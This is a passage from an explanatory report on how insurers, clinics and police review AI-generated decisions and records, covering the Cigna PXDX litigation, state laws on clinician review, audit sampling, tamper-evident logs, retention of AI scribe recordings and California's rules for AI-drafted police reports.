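Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screening and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said that no one loses care, because the reviews happen after treatment. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to pay claims and to decide whether certain services were medically necessary.

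That lawsuit, filed in California in July 2023, is still undecided. The patients accuse Cigna of denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review", according to the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). In March 2025, the judge ruled that some claims were filed too late and accepted that three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PXDX had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked for until March 2027 to argue whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

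### Laws that reserve denials to clinicians

ProPublica reported that many states already required an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer denied it on medical grounds. *California SB 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, goes further and bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed professional may make that decision, "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and their individual circumstances.

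The law covers AI, algorithms and any "other software tool", so an insurer would gain little by arguing that its system is not an algorithm. It also covers reviews after treatment, the kind PXDX performed. When an insurer tells a doctor about a denial, it must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so someone who signs 60,000 denials a month could receive a large number of calls.

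A reviewer who approved 50 denials in ten seconds would almost certainly break this law, since she could not have considered anyone's history, but the violation would be harder to prove. SB 1120 sets maximum times for a decision, such as five business days for most requests made before treatment, but no minimum. It lets regulators inspect the software but does not require insurers to record which files a reviewer opened or for how long.

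Other states have used different wording. *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's, 2026) lists seven new laws, and the table compares four of them with one that Arizona passed in 2025.

| Law | In force from | Main safeguard for denials |
|---|---|---|
| Washington SB 5395 | June 2026 | Only a licensed clinician may deny; AI may not be the sole means |
| Iowa HF 2635 | July 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis |
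| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each denial individually |
| Colorado HB 26-1139 | January 2027 | A competent professional must review and approve |
| Utah SB 319 | January 2027 | The reviewer must use independent medical judgement |

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) finds that the state laws it surveyed share the principle that an insurer may not rely on AI as the sole basis for denying care. That wording alone is a weak protection, because an insurer could argue that a doctor's click makes the decision partly human, even if the doctor read nothing.

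The Arizona Legislature's text is stronger. It requires the medical director to "individually review the denial" and forbids relying solely on recommendations from any other source, which should rule out signing in batches. Earlier versions of the bill concerned AI, according to the American Medical Association, but the final rule applies whether the recommendation comes from AI, a fixed list or a nurse. It may also be less vulnerable to the December 2025 executive order that, according to KFF Health News, seeks to override most state AI regulation.

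Regulators need evidence to enforce any of these rules. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) requires AI systems to keep audit logs, and requires insurers to tell the state who reviews denials and whether a human must approve them. Washington's law provides for annual reporting on AI-assisted denials, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*. These steps are useful, but regulators can't identify an inattentive reviewer from a log of what the AI did unless it also records what the reviewer opened. The laws ensure that a clinician's name is on the denial and give patients grounds to challenge a denial if the clinician didn't read the case. Whether clinicians review the cases will depend on whether regulators ask for the timing data.

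### Matching approval to the time available

Having a person sign every item is right for a doctor's own visit notes. She was in the room, so she can notice what the draft left out, and someone is answerable for each record. US hospitals have little choice, because a federal rule requires every entry to be authenticated. The approach fails when one person has to sign more records than she can read.

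A clinic can prevent this by limiting how many items each person signs. If checking a draft takes three minutes, someone who reviews for four hours a day can handle 80. A limit is easy to explain and to enforce in software, and it forces the clinic to acknowledge a shortage of reviewers. But unsigned drafts pile up, and the next doctor may have to treat a patient without the note. An employer can also get around a limit by appointing more signers, as Wells Fargo did with its vice presidents, so the clinic has to set qualifications too. Even a sensible limit doesn't ensure that signers read what they sign, since Stephan had 72 seconds for each affidavit and used none of it to check the facts.

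Tiers by risk direct the available time to the items that could do the most harm.

| Risk | Examples | Before anyone relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| High | Allergies, medicines and doses, new diagnoses | A clinician checks each item against the recording or with the patient |
| Medium | The rest of a visit note, referral letters | The doctor who saw the patient reads and signs |
| Low | Appointment reminders, filing of documents | Software releases it under a named supervisor |

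If 150 of the 1,000 daily drafts contain a new statement about allergies or medicines, spending five minutes on each of those takes 12.5 hours, less than half the time needed just to read all 1,000. Insurance laws already divide decisions by risk. Colorado, for example, lets AI speed up approvals but requires a person to approve denials. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026) describes a survey in which 68% of companies selling individual major medical insurance used or were exploring AI to approve treatment in advance, but only 12% to deny it.

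The weak point is assigning items to tiers. A rule that sends every new allergy to a clinician would have missed the penicillin error, which was a false statement that the patient had no allergies. The rule has to cover "no known allergies" as well. It should also send a draft to a clinician when the allergy section is blank, since the AI may have left something out.

The clinic could also release some items without individual approval and make a named supervisor accountable for the system's results, as Utah plans for the last phase of its prescription trial. If the clinic marks these items as unreviewed in the record, this is more honest than having someone sign text they did not read. It also puts responsibility on a person who can change the prompt or switch the system off, which an overworked signer usually cannot do. But no one can catch an error before it reaches the patient, so this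 suits only items whose errors are minor and easy to reverse. The supervisor also needs regular figures on how often the system is wrong.

### What a random audit can establish

Random audits can provide those figures. An auditor picks signed or released records at random and compares each one with its source. Audits take much less work than checking every record, and signers cannot prepare for them if the auditor chooses the records after they are signed. Audits find most errors too late to protect the patients concerned, and they leave records outside the sample unchecked. Their main use is to show whether the process as a whole is safe enough to continue.

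The number of records needed follows from a short calculation. If a proportion *p* of records contain a serious error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen records contain none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1%, the chance that 299 records are all free of errors is 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. An auditor who checks 299 records and finds no errors can therefore exclude an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. With 298 records, the chance is just over 5%, so 299 is the minimum. Excluding lower error rates requires many more records.

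| Error rate to exclude | Records needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of clean records. For 299 records, 3/299 is about 1%.

Serious errors can remain after a clean audit. At 1,000 records a day, an error rate just under 1% still puts almost ten serious errors a day into the record. If the auditor finds one failure, she needs a total sample of 473 records with no other failures to exclude a 1% rate. She should set the sample size before she starts, because extending the audit each time it fails would make it too easy to pass.

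The calculation assumes that the auditor notices every failure. If she catches only half of them, finding none in 299 records rules out only failure rates above about 2%, rather than 1%. If she catches a third, as the doctors in the message simulation did, the limit is about 3%. Auditors therefore need the recording and enough time. At ten minutes a record, 299 records take about 50 hours, which a large clinic could manage every few months.

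A clinic's average error rate can also hide one careless signer. Suppose one of 20 doctors signs everything unread and 10% of her notes contain a serious error. If all 20 sign equally often, she adds only half a percentage point to the clinic's overall rate, and only about 15 of the 299 records in the audit would be hers, so the clinic could well pass. To learn about individual doctors, a clinic has to sample each doctor's notes or use other evidence to decide whose to sample more heavily.

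A small sample can still expose a widespread habit. In its separate review of Wells Fargo, the HUD Office of Inspector General (2012) examined 21 loans and found that employees had signed the affidavits for all of them without verifying the facts. If the bank had checked half of its affidavits, the chance of randomly drawing 21 unchecked ones would have been about one in two million.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

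An audit of signed notes measures the errors that remain after review, but it cannot show whether a low error rate is due to the AI or the reviewers. If 1% of signed notes contain a serious error, the AI may have made few mistakes, or it may have made many that the doctors corrected. A clinic can measure the reviewers directly by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many they catch. The simulation with 18 patient messages tested reviewers this way.

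Planting known errors in drafts lets a clinic estimate how many real errors its doctors miss, which it cannot do by counting corrected errors alone. If a clinic plants 60 errors and its doctors catch 40, the estimated catch rate is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 54% to 77%. If the same doctors corrected 60 real errors last month, the drafts probably contained about 60 ÷ 0.67, or 90, and the doctors missed the other 30. This estimate is imprecise, since the uncertainty in the catch rate alone gives a range of about 18 to 51 missed errors.

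The planted errors belong in a test system with copied or invented records. In the live record, a planted error the doctor missed could reach a pharmacy or an AI agent before anyone removed it.

A doctor tested away from real patients has no memory of the visit to compare with the draft, so the clinic can give her the recording or have her watch a short simulated consultation first. Doctors who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual, which would make the catch rate look too high. The errors also have to resemble real ones, because a test full of absurd doses would be too easy. The clinic should draw them from its own past mistakes, including omissions. It should also count false alarms, because a doctor who objected to every line would catch every error.

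### Warning signs in the logs

Audits and planted errors take staff time, but a record system already collects data on every signature. The clearest warning sign is signing faster than anyone can read. A clinic could flag any note signed at a rate of 600 words a minute or more, the doctor's speed in the penicillin example. This threshold would allow for fast readers and familiar template text.

Long runs of unedited drafts are another sign. Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, recommends tracking the share of notes that go out unedited and watching for doctors who stop editing altogether. One unedited note means little, but if 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error and the errors occur independently, a doctor who signs 100 drafts in a row without editing has about a 99.6% chance of signing at least one that contains a serious error.

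| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Signing faster than reading speed | She read the draft earlier | Leave the note open and do something else |
| Dozens of signatures in a minute | She read them first and signed them together | Space out the clicks |
| A long run of unedited drafts | Short, simple visits | Change a comma |
| Never opening the recording | She remembers the visits well | Open it without listening |

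Any of these measures will become less informative once doctors' pay or ratings depend on it. Jodyn Platt, another speaker at the National Academies workshop, cited Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A compulsory 100-second wait before signing would make every review appear to last at least 100 seconds, but it wouldn't make doctors read the record.

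A clinic can reduce gaming of the logs by using them only to decide which doctors to audit more closely. A doctor with many fast signatures would have a larger random sample of signed drafts audited and, if the audit found errors, would get fewer drafts to sign. The audit result is harder to fake because the doctor can improve it only by signing off on fewer errors. Managers also have to want to know whether people read what they sign. Cigna and the mortgage companies already had figures that would have revealed signing without reading, but they used them to track how quickly people worked.

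Speed data can also trigger an immediate check. In the penicillin example, the doctor signed the note at 10:15 and the agent copied the false allergy line at 19:42. A system that flagged the 40-second signature could have blocked the agent from using the note, and the clinic would have had more than nine hours to call the patient to ask about her allergies.

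## Keeping evidence, auditing and correcting records

Auditing an AI-drafted note properly requires comparing it with the recording of the visit, which many clinics will have deleted. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a patient support group's summary of an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that most US institutions, and perhaps all, delete transcripts once the notes are final. That estimate comes from conversations among colleagues and in professional networks, because institutions have not been publishing their policies. Suppliers also keep recordings for different lengths of time. According to Midwest Medical Edition's *Virtual Scribing*, one leading supplier keeps them for a year, but the trend is towards shorter periods.

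### What one visit leaves behind

Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* points out that a single visit can produce audio, a transcript, summaries, draft notes and system logs. The prompt, the doctor's edits and the model version are also worth including among these records, because an investigator may need them later.

| Item | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
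| Audio | What people said | What the doctor saw, felt or thought |
| Transcript | The text the language model received | Whether the speech recognition was right |
| Prompt | The model's instructions | Whether the model followed them |
| First draft | What the AI wrote | Whether anyone read it |
| Edits | What the signer changed | What she checked and left alone |
| Model version | Which other notes may have the same fault | Whether this note has it |
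| Audit log | Who opened and signed the note, and when | What they noticed |

The first draft is the best evidence of who wrote what. In the penicillin example, the audio would show that the patient mentioned her allergy, but the signed note says she has none. Without the draft or a record of the edits, an investigator could not tell whether the AI scribe or the doctor introduced the false line.

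A transcript is weaker evidence than the audio because it is itself AI output. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, a 2026 article, proposes using transcripts for clinical audit that mark the speaker and time of each remark and have measured error rates. Even a perfect transcript covers only what people said aloud. If a doctor examines a patient's abdomen without commenting, the finding will be missing from the transcript but may still be true.

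The supplier holds all of this material, according to Physicians Practice (2026). A clinic can therefore delete its own copy of a recording while the supplier keeps another, or ask for a draft that the supplier has already discarded. Foley & Lardner advise clinics to settle ownership, retention and deletion in the contract, but that contract won't cover recordings a doctor makes with an unapproved app.

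### Three legal categories

The legal medical record is the set of documents an institution treats as its official record of care and releases on request. Institutions largely define it in their own policies. It includes the signed note and usually leaves out the AI's working material.

The designated record set is a category under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law. McDermott's *All about AI scribes* explains that it covers medical records, billing records and anything else a provider uses to make decisions about a patient. Patients can request copies of these records and corrections to them, but have no right to drafts. McDermott considers it unclear whether an AI scribe's recording or transcript belongs in the set, because that depends on how and when the clinic uses it.

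Suppose a doctor leaves a note unfinished for a week, and a colleague uses the transcript to decide on treatment. Because the transcript informed a decision about the patient, it may now be part of the designated record set, even if the clinic's policy calls it temporary. Thompson Coburn's *Compliance Considerations and Practical Guidance for Deploying AI Scribes in Healthcare* (2026) recommends that policies state whether audio and draft transcripts are in the set. That is sensible, but staff also have to follow the policy when they use the material.

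A litigation hold is an instruction to stop deleting anything relevant to a lawsuit or investigation that has begun or that the institution reasonably expects. It overrides the normal deletion schedule and can cover material outside both the legal medical record and the designated record set. If the institution lets relevant audio be deleted, a court may penalise it for destroying evidence. A clinic whose supplier automatically deletes audio after 30 days needs a way to stop deletion for an individual patient on the day a lawyer's letter arrives.

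Alaap Shah, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, suggests sorting AI material into three groups. Content that a clinician has reviewed would go in the medical record, drafts and advisory output would follow a retention policy, and system logs and confidence scores would go in a separate technical file. This keeps the chart readable, but the clinic also needs to store a link from each note to its technical file so that staff can find the right draft years later. Shah's colleague James Flynn warns that "excess AI artifacts muddy" the narrative of clinical decisions, though those artifacts are sometimes the only evidence that a note is wrong.

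### Whether to keep the recording

A recording can expose an error, but it can also protect a doctor, for example when a patient denies being warned about a side effect. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* adds that a verbatim record makes a patient's account harder to ignore or play down. Deleting that record leaves only the clinician's version, which matters most to patients whose symptoms doctors have dismissed.

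Privacy is the best reason to delete recordings. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* observes that doctors have traditionally left asides and off-the-record remarks out of the chart. A recording contains all of them, and it may include facts about relatives and friends who never agreed to the recording. If a year of audio were stolen, it would reveal far more than the notes would. A patient may also withdraw consent halfway through a visit, and the clinic must then decide what to do with the first half of the recording.

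Storing audio recordings of visits is a minor concern. At 32 kilobits a second, adequate for speech, a 15-minute visit takes 3.6 megabytes. A clinic with 1,000 visits a day and 250 working days a year would need about 900 gigabytes a year, less than one ordinary disk holds. Reviewing old recordings for a lawsuit could cost much more than storing them.

According to IPCSG, institutions delete transcripts mainly because they fear malpractice claims. They keep the transcripts long enough to edit the note, then destroy them before a malpractice suit would typically begin. There is a fair argument for this, since a good note leaves things out, and an opposing lawyer could make a harmless difference between note and transcript look suspicious. But deletion also destroys the evidence a patient would need after a serious error and prevents the clinic from learning how often its notes are wrong.

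A reasonable compromise is to keep audio for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and to keep the first draft, edits, model version and audit log for as long as the note. Ninety days would allow time for random audits and for patients to read their notes. The text files reveal much less than the audio, although a draft may contain a private remark that the doctor removed. US clinics have no general duty to keep first drafts, whereas California requires its police forces to keep theirs.

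In the penicillin example, the second doctor looked at the record months later, so a 90-day limit might have helped her only if an audit or the patient had exposed the error first. A clinic could also save the few seconds of audio in which anyone mentions an allergy or a change of medicine, keeping the most useful evidence without the rest of the conversation.

### The Washington ruling

In August 2026, a Washington State court ruled in Raphael v. Mantei that a patient had no right under state law to an AI scribe's recording of her visit. The case is one of the first of its kind in the United States. The March visit was Gail Renee Raphael's last with her primary care doctor, according to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?*. Henry's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that they discussed the doctor's failed attempts to find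 Raphael a rheumatologist. At the end of the video visit, the doctor told Raphael that she was withdrawing from her care.

Raphael asked the Clark County Superior Court for a preliminary injunction that would, among other things, give her access to the recording. Washington law entitles patients to see and copy their recorded healthcare information within 15 working days of a written request. *RCW 70.02.090* makes an exception for information that a provider compiled and uses "solely for litigation, quality assurance, peer review, or administrative purposes". Raphael argued that the exception did not cover the recording.

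The Vancouver Clinic replied that the recording was purely administrative. Its software uses the audio to draft a summary, which the doctor edits and supplements to produce the final note. The American Medical Association (AMA) and Washington's medical and hospital associations supported the clinic. They compared the recording to dictation and handwritten notes, which doctors use to prepare the record. They argued that only the final note contains the doctor's professional judgement and is used in the patient's care. In their view, a ruling for Raphael would have extended the law to a new kind of temporary material.

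The court agreed with the clinic on 7 August. It took the ordinary meaning of "administrative purpose" to be "for the internal operation or use of an institution". The court found that helping doctors with the time-consuming work of writing up a visit met that definition, so the recording was exempt. Henry's account, on the AMA's own website, gives the winning side's arguments in more detail than Raphael's does.

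The comparison with dictation fits how the doctor uses the recording better than it fits what the recording contains. Dictation contains the doctor's own summary, whereas a visit recording also includes everything the patient said. The recording doesn't reflect professional judgement, which is a good reason not to treat it as a clinical note but also makes it useful evidence when patient and doctor disagree about what happened.

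The court's definition is broad, since a clinic uses almost all its records internally. The word "solely" therefore has to limit the exception. A clinic that lets doctors replay recordings to decide on treatment would struggle to argue that it uses them solely for administration. Using them for audits should be safer, because quality assurance is also on the list.

The ruling does not bind other courts. It concerns a patient's right of access under Washington law, and the Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 70.02 RCW* covers discovery, the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit, in a separate section. A patient who sues for malpractice could still request the recording through discovery, although the AMA and its allies believe it should be protected from that too. HIPAA's access rules are also separate.

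A clinic should not delete a recording while a patient's request for it is pending. Washington providers must keep existing healthcare records while a request to copy or correct them is pending, according to Health Information & the Law's *Medical Records Collection, Retention, and Access in Washington*. A clinic might argue that this duty does not cover an exempt recording, but if it deleted the recording and then lost that argument, it could not get the recording back.

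### Making a log tamper-evident

An audit log is useful evidence only if nobody can change it without being detected. In the penicillin example, the doctor opened the draft at 10:14:20 and signed it at 10:15:00. If the log were kept in an ordinary database, an administrator with access could change the opening time to 10:09:20, making the doctor's 40-second review appear to have lasted more than five minutes.

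A tamper-evident log makes such a change detectable by including the hash of each entry in the next one. In the simplest version, with H as the hash function and `+` joining two pieces of text, the log looks like this:

```
h1 = H("10:14:20 Dr A opened draft 1")
h2 = H(h1 + "10:15:00 Dr A signed draft 1")
h3 = H(h2 + "19:42:00 List agent changed allergy list")
```

If the administrator changes the first entry, h1 and every later hash change. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find that the hashes no longer match the stored values.

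An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash after making the change. To guard against this, the clinic regularly sends the latest hash to someone the administrator cannot influence, such as an outside timestamping service. If it sends one every hour, the administrator can rewrite undetected only the entries made since the last deposit. Deleting entries from the end of the log would also be detectable, because the hash held outside would match nothing in the shortened log.

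A court may need to check one patient's entry without seeing everyone else's. Software can arrange the hashes in a tree, combining them in pairs until a single hash covers the whole log. The clinic can then prove that one entry belongs to a log of a million by supplying only about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

The log can also hold a hash of each recording instead of the recording itself, so the clinic can delete the audio on schedule without breaking the chain. If an exact copy of the file turns up later, the clinic can confirm that it is genuine by comparing its hash with the one in the log. That would not work for a recording the patient made on her own phone, because it is a different file with a different hash.

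A tamper-evident log does not make the original entries true. If an AI agent uses the doctor's login, the log will preserve the wrong name. HIPAA's Security Rule requires providers to record and examine activity in systems that hold patient data, but it does not require hash chains, so a clinic that wants them has to ask its supplier.

### Auditing one note

The audit of a single note has four steps, which the penicillin note illustrates.

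1. **Rebuild the draft.** The auditor retrieves the stored first draft or reverses the recorded edits to the signed note. Running the AI scribe again is no substitute, because the same audio can produce a different draft, particularly after an update.
2. **Compare the draft with the signed text.** Software highlights every difference. In the penicillin example there are none.
3. **Test both against the source.** The auditor listens to the recording and lists the allergies, medicines, diagnoses and plans before reading the note. She then looks for each item in both versions. Starting from the recording makes omissions much easier to find.
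4. **Check the signing time.** The log shows that the doctor had the 400-word draft open for 40 seconds and never played the recording.

For each fact, the third step has four possible results.

| Draft | Signed note | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No error |
| Wrong | Right | The signer corrected the AI |
| Wrong | Wrong | The signer missed the AI's error |
| Right | Wrong | The signer introduced an error |

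An auditor who looks only at signed notes can't distinguish the cases in the last two rows. These cases need different remedies, since a better model would prevent the AI's errors but not the doctor's.

The auditor sees the signing time last because it could bias her. If she knows that a doctor signed a note in 40 seconds, she may check that note more closely than the others. The signing time can help explain why the doctor missed an error, but it does not prove that there was one.

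If the clinic has deleted the recording, the auditor can still complete the other three steps. She will know what the doctor changed and how long it took, but not whether the result is accurate. She could check some facts with the patient or a pharmacy, though after several months patients may not remember exactly what they said.

### Recalling notes from a faulty version

Some errors affect many notes at once. Yazdany's slides for the National Academies workshop describe a patient with serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The decision was to stop the drug, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus".

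In an invented example, a supplier finds that one version of its AI scribe repeatedly makes this kind of mistake. A hospital group produces 2,000 AI-drafted notes a day. A quarter of its doctors had the faulty version, which ran for nine days at some point in the past 60. Checking a note takes three minutes.

| What the group can search by | Notes to check | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| AI label only, over 60 days | 120,000 | 6,000 |
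| AI label and the exact nine days | 18,000 | 900 |
| Version | 4,500 | 225 |
| Version and medication instructions | 1,800 | 90 |

With labels alone, one person would need about three years of full-time work, and patients could keep taking the wrong medicine for much of that time. Three people could finish in four days if they had version data and the filter. Health Samurai describes searches like this as one of the main uses of the HL7 guide, but they work only if the software recorded the version when it wrote the note.

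The filter could miss some errors. If the faulty version sometimes left out a medication instruction altogether, the note might contain no others and would be among the 2,700 that the filter excluded. Filtering the transcripts as well would help find these notes, if the transcripts still exist. Otherwise, the group could audit a random 299 of the excluded notes, which would take about 15 hours. Finding no errors would suggest that fewer than about 27 of the 2,700 were faulty.

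Three minutes is also optimistic if the recordings are gone. A reviewer who reads only "Continue tacrolimus" has no reason to doubt it, so the group might have to call patients, starting with those on the most dangerous drugs. After finding the faulty notes, the reviewers still have to trace every copy.

### Where the false allergy entry went

In the penicillin example, correcting the visit note would leave the error in several other places.

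| Place | How the error got there | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy list | The agent copied it from the note | Withdraw the entry and add the penicillin allergy |
| Later notes | Colleagues copied the old text | Amend each note that repeats it |
| AI summaries | The software summarised the note or the list | Withdraw saved summaries and make new ones |
| Billing | The claim omitted the allergy's diagnosis code | Correct the claim if the change matters |
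| Other hospitals | They imported the list or received a letter | Send a notice with the corrected entry |
| Patient portal | It displays the note | Show the amendment and tell the patient |

The false allergy line would rarely change the price of a visit, but an invented examination could if it supported a higher charge. Foley & Lardner warn that a claim based on unreviewed AI text may lead to repayment or scrutiny under the False Claims Act, the US law against defrauding the government. Insurers would have difficulty finding such claims themselves because, according to UTHealth Houston's *Introducing*, a university compliance page, the AI scribe is essentially invisible to them.

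If the agent saved Provenance, the clinic can search for everything that an AI system produced from the faulty note:

```
GET /Provenance?entity=DocumentReference/visit-note
```

In the example, this search would find the allergy entry. It would miss anything stored on another hospital's server, as well as text that a colleague pasted by hand, unless the record system tracks copying. To find these, the clinic needs to check its log of disclosures and search for the wording itself.

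The clinic should mark the false allergy entry as "entered in error", a status that FHIR provides, rather than delete it, because a deleted entry may come back. Suppose another hospital imported "no known allergies" from the clinic in November and sends its own list back in March. If the clinic kept no trace of the withdrawn entry, its software could accept the old error as new information from an independent source.

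### Amendments and notices

The patient in the penicillin example can start the correction herself. HIPAA gives patients the right to request amendments to their designated record set. The provider has 60 days to respond and can extend this once by 30 days if it explains the delay in writing. It may refuse if the record is accurate and complete, or if another organisation created it and can still deal with the request. If the provider refuses, the patient can submit a statement of disagreement, which the provider must attach or link to the disputed record.

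An amendment can correct a record without erasing anything. The provider identifies the affected entries and attaches the correction or a link to it. The original matters because another doctor may have relied on it when she prescribed an antibiotic, and an investigator will need to know what she saw. But the correction has to be prominent, because a doctor in a hurry could read "no known allergies" at the top of a note and never reach the amendment at the bottom.

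The provider must also make reasonable efforts to notify anyone the patient names, and anyone the provider knows has the information and may rely on it to the patient's harm. Other providers covered by HIPAA must then amend their own copies. A useful notice would say: "Our entry of 3 November, 'no known allergies', was wrong. The patient reports a penicillin allergy. Please check any notes, lists or summaries that used our entry." If the provider sent only a new copy of the record, the recipient would have to find the change.

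Sixty days is far too long to leave a dangerous error in a record. A missing allergy warning can be fatal, and even an unnecessary one can deprive a patient of the best antibiotic. A clinic can correct an allergy entry the day the patient calls, mark the correction as patient-reported, and investigate the source afterwards.

Under the Washington ruling, a patient could ask for a correction but not for the recording, even if it would prove her right. The clinic could still listen to the recording before deciding whether to correct the note. If it has deleted the audio, it may have only the patient's memory to weigh against a signed note, and it may give the signature more weight than it should.

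### How errors survive copying

Copying between notes is common enough that correcting one note will often leave the same error in others. Much of the duplicate text that Steinkamp and colleagues found at Penn Medicine came from another author's notes, so the doctor who made the original mistake may not know the other notes exist.

Copied text often contains errors, as Grattan and colleagues found in intensive care, but there is less evidence on how often those errors harm patients. *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings* (Singh and colleagues, 2013) examined 190 diagnostic errors in US primary care. In 14 of them, the clinician had copied an earlier progress note into the new one, and in five of those, copying mistakes contributed to the error. These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate, but they show that copied text can contribute to missed diagnoses.

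AI summaries could make copied errors harder to trace because they can change the wording. A search for "no known allergies" will find pasted copies of that phrase, but it would miss a summary that reworded it as "tolerates all antibiotics", which is also a stronger claim.

### Training new models on AI-written records

Clinical notes are also training data for new AI models. A supplier that trains an AI scribe on signed notes may treat each one as the correct record of its visit, so the false allergy line would become an example to imitate. At the illustrative rates used earlier for busy signers, a training set of 100,000 signed notes would include about 3,500 with a serious error. Training on doctors' edits has the same weakness, because a doctor may have left a draft unedited without reading it.

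Repeated training on AI output can also make models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. Uncommon content disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly poor text. The decline was much smaller when the researchers kept 10% of the original data at each stage. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that adding AI text to the original data, instead of replacing that data, avoided the collapse.

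Neither experiment tested medical records. An AI scribe's note is based on a real conversation, and a doctor may have corrected it, so it contains new information that text generated only from other AI text lacks. Complete collapse therefore seems unlikely. Losing rare details is a more realistic concern in medicine, because an unusual symptom or allergy may be the most important fact in a note.

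AI labels would let a supplier limit how much AI-written text it uses for training, but excluding all of it would leave few recent notes from clinics where most doctors use AI scribes. Notes that someone has checked against the recording would be better training material, but that requires keeping recordings and perhaps sharing them, which patients may not accept. Van Alstin's *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* reports a proposed class action against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, which allegedly let Abridge take recordings offsite and use them to improve its products.

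Correcting a note doesn't change a model that has already trained on the old version. If a clinic's AI supplier trains on the clinic's notes, the clinic should therefore send the supplier any amendments too, so that the supplier can remove the faulty versions before the next round of training.

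## Police reports, court papers and government documents

US clinics can mostly decide for themselves whether to keep an AI scribe's first draft, but California's police forces have had to keep AI-written first drafts of their reports since 1 January 2026. A police report is often the only official account of an incident, as Ferguson points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), and it influences decisions about arrest, detention before trial and plea bargains.

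AI drafts police reports much as it drafts visit notes, but from the audio of an officer's body camera. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) describes the process.

### California's SB 524

California Penal Code section 13663, which the legislature passed as SB 524, sets four main requirements for any official police report that AI wrote in full or in part.

- The report must name every AI program used and state prominently: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."
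- The officer who prepared the report must sign it to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.
- The agency must keep the first draft, meaning the initial text that AI produced on its own, for as long as it keeps the report.
- For the same period, the agency must keep an audit trail showing who used the AI and which video or audio it worked from.

The last two requirements let a defence lawyer trace a disputed sentence. Suppose a suspect says "yeah" while an officer is talking, only to show he is listening, and the report states that he admitted driving the car. If the first draft contains the admission, the AI misread the audio and the officer missed the mistake. If it doesn't, the officer added the admission. The lawyer can use the audit trail to identify which recording to play.

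Police lobbying narrowed the law. According to a police association's statement in KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI*, the original bill would have made agencies keep every AI draft, interim version and final version. An earlier version of the bill also required the audit trail to name anyone who changed the report. The final law does not, so the trail may not show that a sergeant rewrote a sentence before the officer signed.

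According to the legislature's analysis, *SB 524* (2025), the Peace Officers Research Association of California objected that the label would make officers' work look unreliable and that the law might cover spell-checkers. The second objection is weak because the law covers only systems that draft a narrative from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. The first is stronger, since experiments have found that people trust AI-labelled work less. But defendants have more to lose from unnoticed errors than officers do from sceptical readers.

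A draft does not count as the officer's statement under the law. This protects officers from defending the AI's words as their own, and means they adopt the text when they sign it. Section 13663 sets no penalty for breaking its rules and gives courts no instructions for handling an unlabelled report. Outsiders will also struggle to check compliance, because California exempts police narratives from public disclosure, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

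### Utah and other states

Utah's SB 180, passed earlier in 2025, requires a disclaimer on any police report that contains AI-generated text, and the officer must certify that they checked the report for accuracy. EFF considers California's law stronger, partly because it makes departments keep the first draft. A defendant in Utah can learn that AI helped write the report but may have no way to find out which sentences it wrote.

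No third state appears to have followed by early December 2026. In June, Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* (2026) listed only California and Utah. On 30 November, New York lawmakers were still considering how much oversight to require, according to Wooten's *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence* (2026).

Police use of AI to write reports is spreading faster than the laws that regulate it. A small but growing number of Michigan departments have adopted it (Jones, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, 2026), as have several New Jersey towns (News From The States, *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations*, 2026). Where no law applies, a department can omit the label saying that AI was used. Departments in Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins, Colorado, deliberately switched off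 the software's default disclosure, according to Ferguson in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*.

### Axon's disappearing drafts

The best-known product is Draft One, from Axon, which also makes Taser stun guns and many US police body cameras. In July 2025, EFF reported, based on police records and Axon's manuals, that Draft One did not keep the text it generated. An officer edited the draft in a browser window and pasted it into the report. The original disappeared when the window closed, so nobody could later tell the AI's words from the officer's.

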